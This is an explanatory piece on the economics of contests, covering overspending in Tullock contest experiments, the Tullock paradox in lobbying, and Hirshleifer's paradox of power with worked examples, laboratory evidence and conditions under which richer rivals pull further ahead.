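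Overspending loses people little, so they have little reason to correct it. If the prize is 100 and the rival spends 25, somebody who spends 35 ends with 23.3, compared with 25 for spending 25. In a contest between two, wrong guesses about the rival can't explain the overspending, because spending more than a quarter of the prize is never worthwhile, whatever the rival spends.

People may also care about doing better than their rivals. If a contestant cares only about the gap between their own payoff and a rival's, each unit of the prize counts twice, as their gain and as the rival's loss. Two such contestants spend 50 each on a prize worth 100. In general, n of them spend V/n each on a prize worth V, so their total spending equals the value of the prize. In an experiment by Shakun Mago and colleagues, 67 percent of the participants behaved as if their standing in the group mattered to them.

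Duffy and colleagues recently tried to strengthen the motive to outdo others. In their experiment, 336 students competed in groups of four for a prize of 100, which was divided in proportion to what each member invested. From time to time a new participant replaced a group member, who was the lowest earner of the last round in some sessions and was chosen at random in others. People who care only about earnings should invest 18.75, and people who care only about outdoing the others should invest 25, so the threat of replacing the lowest earner should have raised investment. Instead, participants invested 25.4 on average under the threat and 27.5 without it, a difference that was statistically significant only after the early part of the sessions.

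The threat also made investments much less erratic, which suggests that carelessness accounts for some of the overspending in ordinary experiments, though the procedure also removed many of the erratic players. A group that competed without the threat spent about 110 on a prize of 100, even though its members divided the prize. Earlier experiments had found that dividing the prize reduces overspending, but evidently it does not always eliminate overspending.

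Several other explanations depend on the number of rivals. People tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones, which makes a contest against fourteen others look better than it is but a contest between two look worse, so this bias can't explain why pairs overspend. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) analyses rivals who overestimate the effect of their own effort. They spend more if their overconfidence is mild relative to the number of rivals, and less if it is strong, because they then think they need less effort to win. Overconfidence also draws more rivals into the contest. Dislike of risk reduces overspending, and experiments mostly confirm that cautious people bid less.

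The theory predicts changes in spending better than the level of spending. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta 2018) finds that most predictions about the effects of larger prizes, more rivals and unequal rivals hold up in the laboratory. The level also depends on the setting. When Timothy Cason and colleagues let two contestants talk before bidding, the pair usually agreed to spend almost nothing.

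### Why large prizes often attract little spending

Outside the laboratory, by contrast, Tullock noticed that people spend far less on lobbying than the favours at stake are worth. Economists now call this the Tullock paradox. The evidence is rough because, as Hillman and Long point out, outsiders rarely see what people spend on influence, and successful rent seekers prefer to credit their own competence. One of Tullock's explanations was that democratic governments can't hand out money openly, so they have to grant favours in roundabout ways that are worth less to the recipients.

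Tullock's other explanation was that groups often compete for something all their members will share. Suppose two industries, each with ten firms, compete for a regulation worth 10 to every firm in the winning industry. Each industry has 100 at stake, and if each acted as one body, they would spend 50 in total at m = 1. But a firm that pays for lobbying bears the whole cost and gets only a tenth of its industry's benefit. If each firm decides for itself, total spending is 5. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition* proves more generally that total spending on a shared benefit is less than the average stake of a single contender. This effect does not reduce spending by a state or company that acts as one body.

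In *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) model rivals who value each additional unit of the prize less than the last and count the cost of effort separately. If the value of a share grows with the square root of its size, a prize four times as large attracts only twice the effort, so rivals use up half as large a fraction of it. They can therefore spend more than a small prize is worth in money, as in the laboratory, but only a little of what a very large one is worth, as in lobbying. The explanation depends on counting costs separately, which seems reasonable for a lobbyist who spends time to gain status but less convincing when rivals pay for effort with the same kind of wealth they hope to win.

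### When effort also creates value

The calculations so far count all effort as waste. But as Sheremeta notes, society may welcome the extra spending in a research race because other people benefit from the results. The size of the loss then depends on who receives the value the research creates.

If each unit of effort still costs 1 but creates something worth 0.5, all of which goes to outsiders, the rivals have no reason to change their behaviour. Two rivals together still spend 50 on a prize of 100 at m = 1, outsiders gain 25, and the net loss is 25. If a unit of effort were worth more than 1 to outsiders, the contest would benefit society as a whole. Some contests exist for this purpose. Duffy and Matros (2021), for example, compare lotteries and all-pay auctions as ways of raising money for a public good.

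If the new value is added to the prize, the rivals do respond. Each one's share of the addition equals half its own effort, so it recovers 0.5 of every unit it spends, whatever the other does. This halves the net loss on each unit of effort, and the rivals exert twice as much. Together they spend 100 and enlarge the prize to 150, which leaves them with a total of 50, the same as if their effort had created nothing.

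| What a unit of effort creates | Total effort | Value created | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 for outsiders | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 added to the prize | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the last case, the rivals spent as much as the original prize was worth but lost only half that amount, so spending alone overstates the waste. However, productive effort does not necessarily make a contest less costly.

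The calculation also changes when there would be no prize without effort. Take the research race described earlier, in which the best idea wins. Suppose that each firm pays 5 for one experiment, that each idea is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and that the winner earns the full value of its idea. With k experiments, the best idea is worth 100k/(k+1) on average. Firms enter until there are 19 of them, which together spend 95 to produce a best idea worth 95, so nothing is left. But some of that spending is necessary, because without experiments there would be no idea. The best plan is to run three or four experiments, which leaves 60 after costs, so the loss from the race is 60, not 95. More experiments would still improve the best idea, but by less than they cost. If competitors and customers also benefit from the winning idea, the best number of experiments is higher and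 the loss from the race is smaller.

Effort can also be useful because of what it reveals. Frankel and Kartik add to their model employers who invest more in workers they believe to be able. When workers differ widely in ability, the gain from better investments exceeds what workers spend on signals. In other contests, effort does harm beyond the resources it uses up, as when fighting ruins farmland or a race raises the risk of a disaster. If each unit of effort destroys 0.5 for outsiders, the two rivals still spend 50 between them, but the total loss is 75.

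## Why the weaker side invests a larger share of what it has

Wealth makes no difference in the fixed-prize model, so Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, used the model with production to study rich and poor rivals. He found that the poorer side often improves its relative position, because it has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. This is surprising because the richer side might be expected to buy more strength, take more of the output and grow richer still.

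### The model

As before, each of two sides divides its endowment, R, between production, E, and fighting, F:

R1 = E1 + F1

R2 = E2 + F2

The productive efforts together yield an output, I:

I = A·(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

The parameter A measures general productivity, so it rises as technology improves. The parameter s measures complementarity, or how much each side's production adds to the value of the other's. At s = 1, output is A times the sum of the two efforts, so it makes no difference who produces. At higher values of s, the two sides produce more together than either could alone. With A = 1 and s = 2, for example, one side putting in 100 units produces 100, but two sides putting in 50 each produce 200. *The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022), which reconstructs the model in computer code, gives trade as an example, with s rising as two countries' economies become more closely linked.

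All output goes into the common pool, I. The ratio form, with efforts F1 and F2, determines side 1's share, p1, and side 1's income is p1 times I.

### Solving the additive case

Take s = 1 and A = 1, so that output is E1 + E2. Suppose side 1 moves one small unit from production to fighting. Its share of the pool rises by m·p1·p2/F1, which is worth that amount times I. The pool shrinks by one unit, and side 1 would have received a fraction p1 of it. At the best level of fighting the gain equals the loss:

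m·p1·p2·I / F1 = p1

The p1 on each side cancels, which leaves F1 = m·p2·I. The same steps for side 2 give F2 = m·p1·I.

Each side's fighting effort is therefore proportional to its rival's share. This rules out unequal efforts. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, it would have the larger share, but then the two equations would require side 1 to fight less than side 2. The only way out of the contradiction is for both sides to spend the same amount and get half of the output each. Replacing p1 and p2 with one half, and I with R1 + R2 - 2F, gives

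F = m(R1 + R2) / (2(1 + m))

Output is then (R1 + R2)/(1 + m), and each side receives half of it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reach the same solution and say that insecurity cancels out the effect of unequal endowments.

With endowments of 120 and 80 and m = 1, the formula gives F = 50 for both sides. The richer side puts 42 percent of its endowment into fighting and the poorer side 62.5 percent. They have 70 and 30 left for production, so the pool holds 100 and each side takes 50. Equivalently, each side keeps half of what it makes and captures half of what the other makes. The richer side keeps 35 and takes 15, while the poorer side keeps 15 and takes 35.

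The two sides end up equal, with 50 each, but both have less than they would have had without fighting. The richer side would have had 120, so it loses 70, and the poorer side would have had 80, so it loses 30.

### Why poverty does not make fighting dearer

Side 1's income is p1·(R1 + R2 - F1 - F2), which depends on the endowments R1 and R2 only through their sum. The same is true of side 2's income, so the two sides face the same problem, except that neither can spend more than it owns. Each unit spent on fighting reduces joint output by one unit, whether the richer or the poorer side spends it, and an equal increase in strength helps either side by the same amount.

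In the model, each side cares only about its total income, so the last unit of income is worth as much to a poor side as to a rich one. The poor side's own output is also no safer than anyone else's, so holding back from the fight would not secure it a minimum to live on. People who think of arms as a luxury may find it odd that the weaker side invests a larger share, because a poor household that buys a lock gives up food it needs, whereas a rich one hardly notices the expense.

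Suppose two sides with endowments of 120 and 80 each spend half on fighting, that is 60 and 40. The other halves form a common pool of 100, of which the richer side gets 60. If the poorer side spent one more unit on fighting, it would gain about 0.6 and lose 0.4, because it bears only 40 percent of the loss when the pool shrinks. The richer side would gain about 0.4 and lose 0.6, because it has less left to take from its rival and a larger stake in the pool. So the poorer side should fight more and the richer side less, until both spend 50.

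Because only the sum of the endowments matters, a gift from one side to the other before the contest does not change the outcome. If the richer side gave its rival 20 units, both would own 100, put 50 into fighting and end with 50, as before. Growth on one side also benefits both equally. If the richer side's endowment rises from 120 to 160, both sides raise their fighting effort from 50 to 60, and both incomes rise from 50 to 60. Of the 40 extra units, fighting uses up 20 and each side gains 10.

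Low productivity, unlike a small endowment, reduces the output lost to each unit of fighting. Suppose that each side has 100 units of resources, but one turns each unit it puts into production into 4 units of output and the other into only 1. Each unit put into fighting then shrinks the pool by 4 if it comes from the productive side and by 1 if it comes from its rival. In the solution that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive for this case, at m = 1, the productive side puts about 42 units into fighting and the unproductive side about 83. The unproductive side takes two thirds of the pool of 250, or about 167, and the productive side gets about 83. Without fighting, the productive side would have had 400 and the unproductive side 100, so fighting reverses which side is richer. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) count this inverse link between productivity and reward among the main ways in which models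 with conflict differ from standard economics.

The two results are easy to confuse because poor countries and people often have both few resources and low productivity. A side with a small endowment can at best draw level with its rival in the additive model, while a side with low productivity can overtake its rival because it has a comparative advantage in fighting.

### The strong form, the weak form and the corner

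The equal split requires the poorer side to be able to afford the amount in the formula. If R2 is the smaller endowment, F can be no larger than R2, and rearranging this condition gives

R1/R2 ≤ (2 + m)/m

The limit is 3 when m = 1. It rises to 5 when m = 0.5 and falls to 2 when m = 2, because both sides fight more when the contest is more decisive, and a poor side runs out of resources sooner. Within the limit, the paradox of power holds in what Hirshleifer called its strong form, where both sides end up with equal incomes. In the weak form, incomes remain unequal, but the gap is smaller than the gap in endowments.

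Beyond the limit the poorer side is at a corner solution, where it puts everything it has into fighting and would spend more if it could. With endowments of 800 and 100 and m = 1, the poorer side spends all 100. The richer side's best response makes total fighting equal to the square root of 900 times 100, which is 300, so it spends 200. That leaves it 600 for production, while the poorer side produces nothing. The richer side takes two thirds of the 600, or 400, and the poorer side gets 200, so an endowment ratio of 8 to 1 becomes an income ratio of 2 to 1.

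At that point another unit of fighting would gain the poorer side about 1.33 and lose it only 0.33, but it has no production left to give up. The richer side could put in much more than twice the poorer side's effort, but chooses not to because its income would fall. Raising its effort from 200 to 300 would increase its share from 67 to 75 percent but shrink the pool from 600 to 500, reducing its income from 400 to 375.

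If m = 1 and the richer side owns r times as much as the poorer one, with r above 3, the same calculation gives the richer side an income √(1 + r) − 1 times the poorer side's.

| Endowments | Spent on fighting | Part of endowment spent | Incomes | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | 42% and 62.5% | 50 and 50 | 1 to 1 |
| 150 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 33% and 100% | 50 and 50 | 1 to 1 |
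| 800 and 100 | 200 and 100 | 25% and 100% | 400 and 200 | 2 to 1 |
| 2,400 and 100 | 400 and 100 | 17% and 100% | 1,600 and 400 | 4 to 1 |

In the last two rows the poorer side ends with more than it started with. At m = 1 this happens whenever it owns less than a third of what its rival owns, which is exactly where the strong form stops holding. A moderately poor side thus catches up with its rival but ends with less than it started with, while a very poor side gains without fully catching up. A side with 80 against 120 would therefore accept a peace agreement guaranteeing that both keep what they produce, but a side with 100 against 800 would refuse it, because it can expect 200 from a contest in which it produces nothing.

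Great inequality also reduces the waste. In the first two rows, fighting uses up half of everything the two sides own. With endowments of 800 and 100 it uses up a third, and with 2,400 and 100 a fifth, because the poorer side has little to fight with and the richer side needs little to hold it off. Wittenberg's *To Prey or Not to Prey* finds, in a more general version of the model, that predation is lowest either when effort spent on claiming the other's output has little effect or when one side has become marginal.

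### What complementarity changes

The equal split also depends on s = 1. Suppose that s = 2, the endowments are 120 and 80, and both sides still spend 50 on fighting and produce with the remaining 70 and 30. Taking one unit out of production would then shrink the pool by about 1.7 if the richer side did it and by about 2.5 if the poorer side did, whereas with s = 1 the loss would be the same for both. The losses differ because the two sides' productive efforts now complement each other, so an extra unit adds more to the pool when it comes from the poorer side, whose productive effort is scarcer.

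The poorer side therefore holds back a little. At m = 1 the richer side spends 53 and the poorer side 45, or 44 and 56 percent of their endowments. Output is about 199, and incomes are about 107 and 91. The ratio of richer to poorer falls from 1.5 in endowments to about 1.18 in incomes, so the weak form holds and the strong form does not. Garfinkel and Skaperdas likewise warn that the equal split may not hold under more general assumptions about production.

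Both sides are much better off than they were with s = 1, when each ended with 50, because s = 2 allows higher output for any given effort. They still put 98 of their combined endowments of 200 into fighting, compared with 100 before, so close economic ties hardly reduce the fighting in this example, even though they make peace more valuable.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers often use "the paradox of power" for three different claims: that the weaker side spends a larger share of what it has, that it spends as much as the stronger side, and that it improves its relative position.

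The claim about shares of endowment requires the weakest assumptions. It holds in every row of the table, and would hold even if wealth did not affect how much each party spends. When each party spends 25 competing for a fixed prize of 100, that is 2.5 percent of an endowment of 1,000 but 50 percent of an endowment of 50. Finding that small countries spend a larger share of their income on arms than their large rivals do is therefore only weak evidence that Hirshleifer's mechanism is at work.

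It is a much stronger claim that the poorer side matches the richer side's spending in absolute terms. This fails at a corner, where the poorer side spends everything it has and still falls short, and when the two sides' production is complementary. Equal spending also does not guarantee equal incomes. Suppose that half of what each side produces is safe from capture and the other half goes into the pool. With endowments of 120 and 80 at m = 1, both sides then spend 25 on fighting. They split the pool evenly, but the richer side has more safe output, so they end with 85 and 65, which narrows the gap between them from 40 to 20.

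The poorer side gains ground when the ratio of incomes is smaller than the ratio of endowments. It can do this without matching its rival's spending, as the side with 100 against 800 does. But heavy spending does not ensure it. If m were 4 instead of 1, efforts of 200 and 100 would divide the output 16 to 1, and the poorer side would fall further behind despite spending all it had. Hirshleifer therefore limits the claim to contests that are not too decisive.

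None of the three claims implies that the weaker side usually wins. In the additive model with equally productive sides, its chance of winning is at most even. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer*, mention Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation defeating a larger one. The war is consistent with the model, in which an underdog that fights hard has a fair chance, but a single victory can't show whether that chance was even or small. The war is also weak evidence about how each side divides its endowment, since the United States had many other uses for its resources and the two economies' output never formed a common pool.

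Hirshleifer also used the paradox to explain why some governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor. He argued that the poor put more of their effort into politics, while the rich find it more profitable to keep producing. But majority voting would produce the same transfers in a country where the poor have more votes, even if they put no special effort into politics, so the transfers alone do not favour his explanation. Laboratory experiments can test the paradox more cleanly because the experimenter can assign the endowments and set the value of m.

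### The first laboratory test

Durham and colleagues ran 24 experiments with 279 participants. In each round, two players divided their endowments between production and fighting, then shared the total output according to the ratio form. Abbink points out in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict* that most experiments on rent seeking instead use a lottery to pick a single winner. Because the players here divided the output, a dislike of gambling can explain little of what they did.

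The 12 treatments varied the endowments, from equal to very unequal, the decisiveness parameter m, which was either 1 or 4, and whether participants kept the same partner throughout or met changing partners. Depending on the endowments and m, theory predicted the strong form of the paradox, the weak form, or no paradox, in which case the rich would stay as far ahead as before or move further ahead.

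Players with equal endowments should put half of them into fighting at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 4, which would leave only a fifth of the possible output. Players with unequal endowments should still end up equal up to an endowment ratio of 3 to 1 at m = 1, but only up to 1.5 to 1 at m = 4.

The predictions about the paradox broadly held. According to Abbink, poorer players caught up only in the treatments where theory predicted it, and players fought more when decisiveness was high. A general sympathy for the underdog or a taste for equality could have produced gains for the poorer players in every treatment, but neither would explain why the gains disappeared when the model predicted that they would.

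The main failure came at the corner, where the poorer players should in theory have put everything into fighting but generally kept something back for production. Durham and colleagues observed that any deviation at a corner, whatever its cause, can only reduce the amount of fighting. This is a fair defence, because a player who aims for the maximum but occasionally slips will average less than it. But holding back affects the result the experiment was meant to test. In the example with 800 and 100, a poorer side that put 80 into fighting instead of 100 would end with 177 instead of 200, and the income ratio would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

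Overall, players fought somewhat less than theory predicted, whereas participants in contests for a fixed prize usually spend far too much. The position of the equilibrium may explain part of this difference. Between equal players in the production game, the equilibrium is in the middle of the permitted range at m = 1 and near the top at m = 4, so careless choices would leave the average level of fighting unchanged or lower it, rather than raise it as in most fixed-prize experiments.

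Cooperation seems to account for another part. Durham and colleagues compared the players' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with the cooperative solution, in which both sides fight as little as possible and so produce the largest total income. The choices were far closer to the Nash equilibrium but drifted toward cooperation. The drift was stronger among players who kept the same partner, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Deviations from the equilibrium also tended to go together, as one would expect if restraint on one side encouraged restraint on the other. Durham and colleagues concluded that some players were learning to cooperate.

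Cooperation of this kind need not weaken the paradox. If the sides with 120 and 80 both cut their fighting from 50 to 40, the pool grows from 100 to 120, and each side takes 60 instead of 50. Both are better off and still equal. The paradox can weaken only when the poorer side holds back more than the richer one, as it did at the corner.

### Later experiments

Later researchers mostly changed the game instead of repeating it, so the evidence for the paradox still depends heavily on the 1998 study. The later results concern separate parts of the argument.

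One of them concerns corners, where a player's best choice is to put everything or nothing into one activity. Abbink describes an experiment by Carter and Anderton in which only one player's output was open to seizure. That player first chose how much to spend on defence, and the other then divided an endowment between production and attack. Theory predicted that as attacks became more effective, the attacker would go from spending nothing on attack to spending everything on it, and then to dividing the endowment between attack and production. Carter and Anderton tested one level of effectiveness from each range, with eight rounds in fixed pairs. More than half of all observations matched the prediction exactly, and more than two thirds did in the final rounds. Attackers chose their best response 86 percent of the time. People can evidently learn to make extreme choices when those earn the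 most, though these attackers had an easier task than the poor players in the 1998 study, because they knew the other side's decision before making their own.

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues used an extended version of the production game and found a larger effect of repeated play. Fighting fell considerably when the same players met repeatedly, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, though often only after heavy early fighting. This supports the interpretation that the players in the 1998 study were learning to cooperate. It also means that the one-shot equilibrium, on which the paradox rests, may be a poor guide to the behavior of long-term rivals.

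*Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) combined unequal endowments with bargaining. In some sessions both players received 5 units, and in others one received 7 and the other 3. Each player divided their units between a private defence fund and a joint fund, which the experimenters topped up by one unit to represent the gains from trade. Then each player demanded a share of the joint fund. If the demands together exceeded the fund, either player could give way. If neither did, one of them won everything in a lottery weighted by their defence spending.

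Most of Clarke and Sopher's participants spent more on defence than the risk-neutral prediction, the reverse of the 1998 shortfall. Many then compromised even when a fight would have paid better on average, and Clarke and Sopher found signs of both caution and generosity in these choices. The design differs from Hirshleifer's model in too many ways to count as a replication. The lottery alone may affect spending, since it makes the final stage resemble the fixed-prize contests in which people usually overspend. Clarke and Sopher also describe the 1998 result as support for the idea that higher decisiveness leads to more conflict. Hirshleifer's model also predicts this, but it is a separate finding from the poorer side's relative gains.

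Lacomba and colleagues tested those gains more closely in another experiment, in which they varied the rule for dividing the output. Inequality between the players rose under an all-pay auction and fell under a less decisive rule. This agrees with Hirshleifer's view that the poorer side improves its relative position only if the contest is not too decisive.

Teams may behave differently from individuals. *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’* (2015) reports an experiment in which people decided how much to contribute to their team's effort in a competition with another team. Competition raised contributions when the teams' endowments were equal or moderately unequal, but not when they were very unequal. Hirshleifer's model predicts that the poorer side will spend everything it has when inequality is greatest. But the model treats each side as a single decision-maker, whereas a poor side made up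 of many people first has to persuade them to contribute.

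## When the stronger side pulls further ahead

The model behind the paradox of power assumes that the contest is not too decisive, that both sides want the prize equally, that each side acts as one person and that the two compete only once. Each assumption fails in some real rivalries, and when one does, the richer side can end up further ahead than it started.

### How decisive the contest has to be

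Hirshleifer wrote in the abstract of his 1991 paper that the richer side gains ground only if decisiveness, m, is "sufficiently high". He gave no number there, but in the additive model m has to exceed 3.

The richer side can pull ahead only if the ratio of endowments exceeds (2 + m)/m, the limit beyond which the poorer side puts everything into fighting. Let r be the ratio of endowments, R1/R2, and f the ratio of fighting efforts, F1/F2. The richer side's best response, F1 = m·p2·I, then becomes

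r = f(1 + m + f^m)/m

Both incomes come from the same pool, so their ratio is f^m. The richer side gains relatively if f^m is greater than r, which simplifies to

f^(m-1)·(m - f) > m + 1

For m above 1, the left side is largest at f = m - 1, where it equals (m - 1)^(m-1). At m = 3 this is 4, exactly the same as m + 1. Below 3 it always falls short of m + 1, and above 3 it exceeds it, so there are then some endowments at which the richer side pulls ahead. With endowments of 1,050 and 100, a ratio of 10.5 to 1, the results are:

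| m | Richer side spends | Output | Incomes | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 811 | 572 and 239 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 240 | 810 | 690 and 120 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 218 | 832 | 759 and 73 | 10.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 200 | 850 | 800 and 50 | 16 to 1 |

The poorer side spends all of its 100 in every row. It ends up with more than twice that amount at m = 1, but only half of it at m = 4. The richer side spends less at m = 4 than at m = 1, because at m = 4 putting in twice the rival's effort wins sixteen times the rival's share.

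Even when decisiveness is high, whether the gap grows also depends on the endowment ratio. At m = 4, the gap narrows for ratios up to about 2.2 to 1 and widens for ratios between that and about 235 to 1. At higher ratios it narrows again, because the richer side's fighting effort grows much more slowly than its wealth.

Hwang estimates m at 3.42 for battles of the Second World War, just above the threshold, and at 0.70 for those of the seventeenth century, far below it. At 3.42, a side that owned between about 3 and 50 times as much as its rival would pull further ahead. But a war consists of many battles, and the higher estimate may be too high, so these figures don't establish that modern war favours the richer side.

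The threshold is lower when neither side can keep resources for production. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), each side fights with everything it owns and the winner takes the resources of both. The richer side gains on average when m is above 1, and the poorer side gains when m is below 1. If the sides start with 120 and 80, the richer one can expect to end with about 138 at m = 2 but only 110 at m = 0.5. In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side spends only a small part of its wealth on fighting, which protects the poorer side until m reaches 3.

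### Large prizes, unequal stakes and better fighters

A very large prize removes the same restraint. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, considers two nations that compete for an outside resource and can spend no more than they own. At m = 1, they gain equally as long as the poorer nation's wealth is at least a quarter of the prize's value. If the prize is worth 100 and the poorer nation owns only 9, it spends all 9 and a rich rival spends 21. Net of spending, the poorer nation gains 21 and the rival gains 49.

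If the prize is large compared with what both nations own, both spend everything. With endowments of 12 and 4 and a prize of 100, they gain 63 and 21 at m = 1, after subtracting what they spend. This is the same 3 to 1 ratio as their endowments. At m = 2 they gain 78 and 6, a ratio of 13 to 1. So in this case too, the richer side pulls further ahead whenever decisiveness is above 1.

So far both sides have valued the prize equally. When their valuations differ, their efforts at m = 1 are in the same ratio as those valuations, as in the earlier example of a resource worth 100 to one party and 50 to another. The general solution in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) implies that this also holds for lower values of m.

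Suppose that in the example the side that values the prize more owns 1,000 and the other owns 60. They still spend 22.2 and 11.1, and after costs they gain 44.4 and 5.6 on average. The poorer side spends 18.5 percent of what it owns, against the richer side's 2.2 percent, and still falls further behind. If the valuations were swapped, the poorer side would spend twice as much as its rival and win two thirds of the time.

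The prize can plausibly be worth more to either side. An offshore oilfield is worth more to a country that already has drilling ships, while a border province may matter more to a small country that can't survive without it. So when a small country fights hard, the reason may be less that it is poor than that it has more at stake. North Vietnam, for example, was fighting over the future of its own country, while the United States could lose the war and remain secure.

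Wealth can also buy better fighters. If each unit of the richer side's effort counts three times as much, the two sides still spend equal amounts at m = 1. But for a prize of 100, the richer side's payoff is 56.25 and the poorer side's is 6.25, a ratio of 9 to 1, so the advantage in payoff is the square of the advantage in fighting.

Bakshi and Dasgupta (2021) point out in *Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision* that skills are often useful for both production and fighting. Lobbying groups want good lawyers, and modern armies need skilled technicians. This weakens the argument that unproductive rivals have a comparative advantage in fighting. In the previous section's example, a side four times as productive as its rival ended with 83 against the rival's 167. If its resources were also four times as effective in fighting, it would end with about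 153 against 124.

### Groups that also fight among themselves

A country or community that wins a resource still has to divide it among its members, who may also fight over it. Lopez Cruz and Torrens (2019) modelled both conflicts and found the paradox of power within groups but not between them. Bakshi and Dasgupta write that the internal and external conflicts in this model take place at different stages, and that inequality matters because it changes what people give up when they fight.

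In Bakshi and Dasgupta's own model, the two conflicts happen at the same time and the paradox fails in both. Two communities, each with a rich, a middle and a poor member, compete for an outside resource, and the members of each also compete over their community's share. Everyone then divides what they have left between private consumption and something the whole community shares, such as a religious institution or a park.

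The less wealthy members of a community may leave the rich to fund a shared good, such as a park. Someone who takes money from a rich neighbour then has more to spend but gets a smaller park, whereas taking from the other community has no such drawback. The less wealthy therefore put less effort into conflict within their community and more into conflict with the other one. This tendency grows as they become better off, because the model assumes that people with more private consumption care more about the shared good. As a result, richer individuals do better within their community, and richer communities do better against their rivals.

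Bakshi and Dasgupta support that assumption with an observation by the historian Eric Hobsbawm about British volunteers in the South African War of 1899 to 1902. Working-class enlistment rose and fell with unemployment, as one would expect if people fight when they have less to give up, but white-collar enlistment did not. The example suggests that each model may be right for a different group of people.

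Data on conflicts between ethnic and religious groups don't settle whether poorer groups catch up. Some of the research that Bakshi and Dasgupta review finds more conflict where the income gap between groups is wide, but a study of India found that violence between Hindus and Muslims intensified when the gap narrowed. These studies don't show which side gains, because they measure how often or how severely groups fight.

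### When an early win discourages the loser

Many contests consist of a series of battles. Harris and Vickers (1987) introduced two standard ways to model them. In a race, the prize goes to the first side to win a set number of battles. In a tug-of-war, it goes to the first side to lead by a set number of wins. Deng and colleagues cite the contest between Sony and JVC over home video standards as an example of a long series in which no single success was decisive.

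In a best-of-three race between equal rivals for a prize of 100, with m = 1 in each battle, the side that wins the first battle has more to gain from winning the second. If the follower wins the second battle, both sides fight a deciding battle in which each spends 25 and can expect a net gain of 25. Winning the second battle is therefore worth 25 to the follower, who gets nothing by losing it. It is worth 75 to the leader, who gets the whole prize by winning it but can expect only 25 from a deciding battle.

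The leader spends 14.1 and the follower 4.7, down from 16.4 each in the first battle. The follower has a 25 percent chance of winning the second battle and a 12.5 percent chance of winning the prize. In this discouragement effect, the follower spends less because its prospects are poor, which lets the leader spend less too and still stay ahead. Neither side's strength or wealth has changed since the start, so a lucky first win is enough to cause the effect.

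Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, asked whether followers try harder than leaders, as the car rental company Avis claimed to do in its advertising. In the model, two rivals compete over several periods, and in each period one is ahead or they are even. They try hardest when they are even. In the last period, a leader and a follower try equally hard, because the leader is defending exactly what the follower is trying to take. In every earlier period, the leader tries harder. A follower who catches up must work harder in the next period, which makes catching up less valuable, while a leader who stays ahead avoids that extra work.

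Rasmusen, who never published the paper, warned that the results of such models depend on their assumptions. For example, a leader whose effort could not protect the lead would stop trying. Deng and colleagues also mention work by Alan Gelder in which a follower who faces a severe penalty for losing may try much harder than the leader.

Deng and colleagues find that rivals in a best-of-three race for a prize of 100 spend 64 on average, compared with 50 in a single battle. In a tug-of-war, requiring a larger lead can add more battles, but total spending stays below a fixed limit that is less than the full prize, however large the required lead. As the leader moves further ahead, the follower gives up long before the contest is over.

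They trace this to a property they call exchangeability, which means that only the number of past wins and losses matters, not their order. An early win then counts for the rest of the contest. If the prize instead goes to the first side to win a set number of battles in a row, a single defeat cancels the leader's progress, and spending approaches the full value of the prize as that number grows. The difference is already visible when the number is two:

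| Prize of 100, m = 1 | Best of three | Two wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort after the first battle | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Follower's effort after the first battle | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Follower's chance of the prize | 12.5% | 25% |
| Total spending on average | 64 | 68 |

More generally, Deng and colleagues prove that rivals in a long contest together spend nearly the full value of the prize only if the leader still has reason to try and the follower always has a good enough chance of taking the lead. They suggest that competition over emerging technologies may work this way when changes in the environment can undo an incumbent's advantage. Both sides keep spending while the follower still has a chance, which reduces how much the follower benefits from having it.

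### When winnings buy more strength

In these series, an early win brings a side closer to the prize but does not make it stronger. A side that can invest its winnings may gain a further advantage. Suppose that, in the additive model, each side's income becomes its endowment for the next round and neither side plans beyond the current round. At m = 1, an endowment ratio of 10.5 to 1 falls to 2.4 to 1 after one round, and the sides are equal after two. At m = 4, the same starting ratio rises to 16, then 24, then 34, and approaches about 235.

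The starting position also matters. At m = 4, a ratio of 2 to 1 shrinks until the sides are equal after four rounds, while any ratio between about 2.2 and 235 to 1 keeps growing. Two pairs of rivals with nearly the same initial inequality can therefore diverge, with one pair becoming equal and the other more unequal. Rivals who plan ahead would behave differently near the tipping point between these outcomes, because each would have an extra reason to fight for a better position in the next round.

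Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models rivals who do look ahead. Power is an asset that wears out without upkeep, and building it faster takes disproportionately more resources. The chances of winning follow the difference form. Closely matched rivals keep building because each has to keep up with the others, while rivals far apart in power have less reason to build. In a large enough society, equality is no longer stable and power ends up with a few. Papazyan offers this as an explanation of the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that every large organisation ends up controlled by a small group.

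The difference form helps explain why the number of rivals matters. The gain from an extra unit of strength is proportional to p(1 - p), where p is a side's chance of winning. If two rivals have chances of 80 and 20 percent, this is 0.16 for both, so they have the same incentive to add strength. If three rivals have chances of 80, 10 and 10 percent, it is 0.16 for the leader but only 0.09 for each of the others. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2025), Papazyan's slides for an earlier version, describes this path to dictatorship, in which the leader builds power faster than the others and high costs stop them from catching up.

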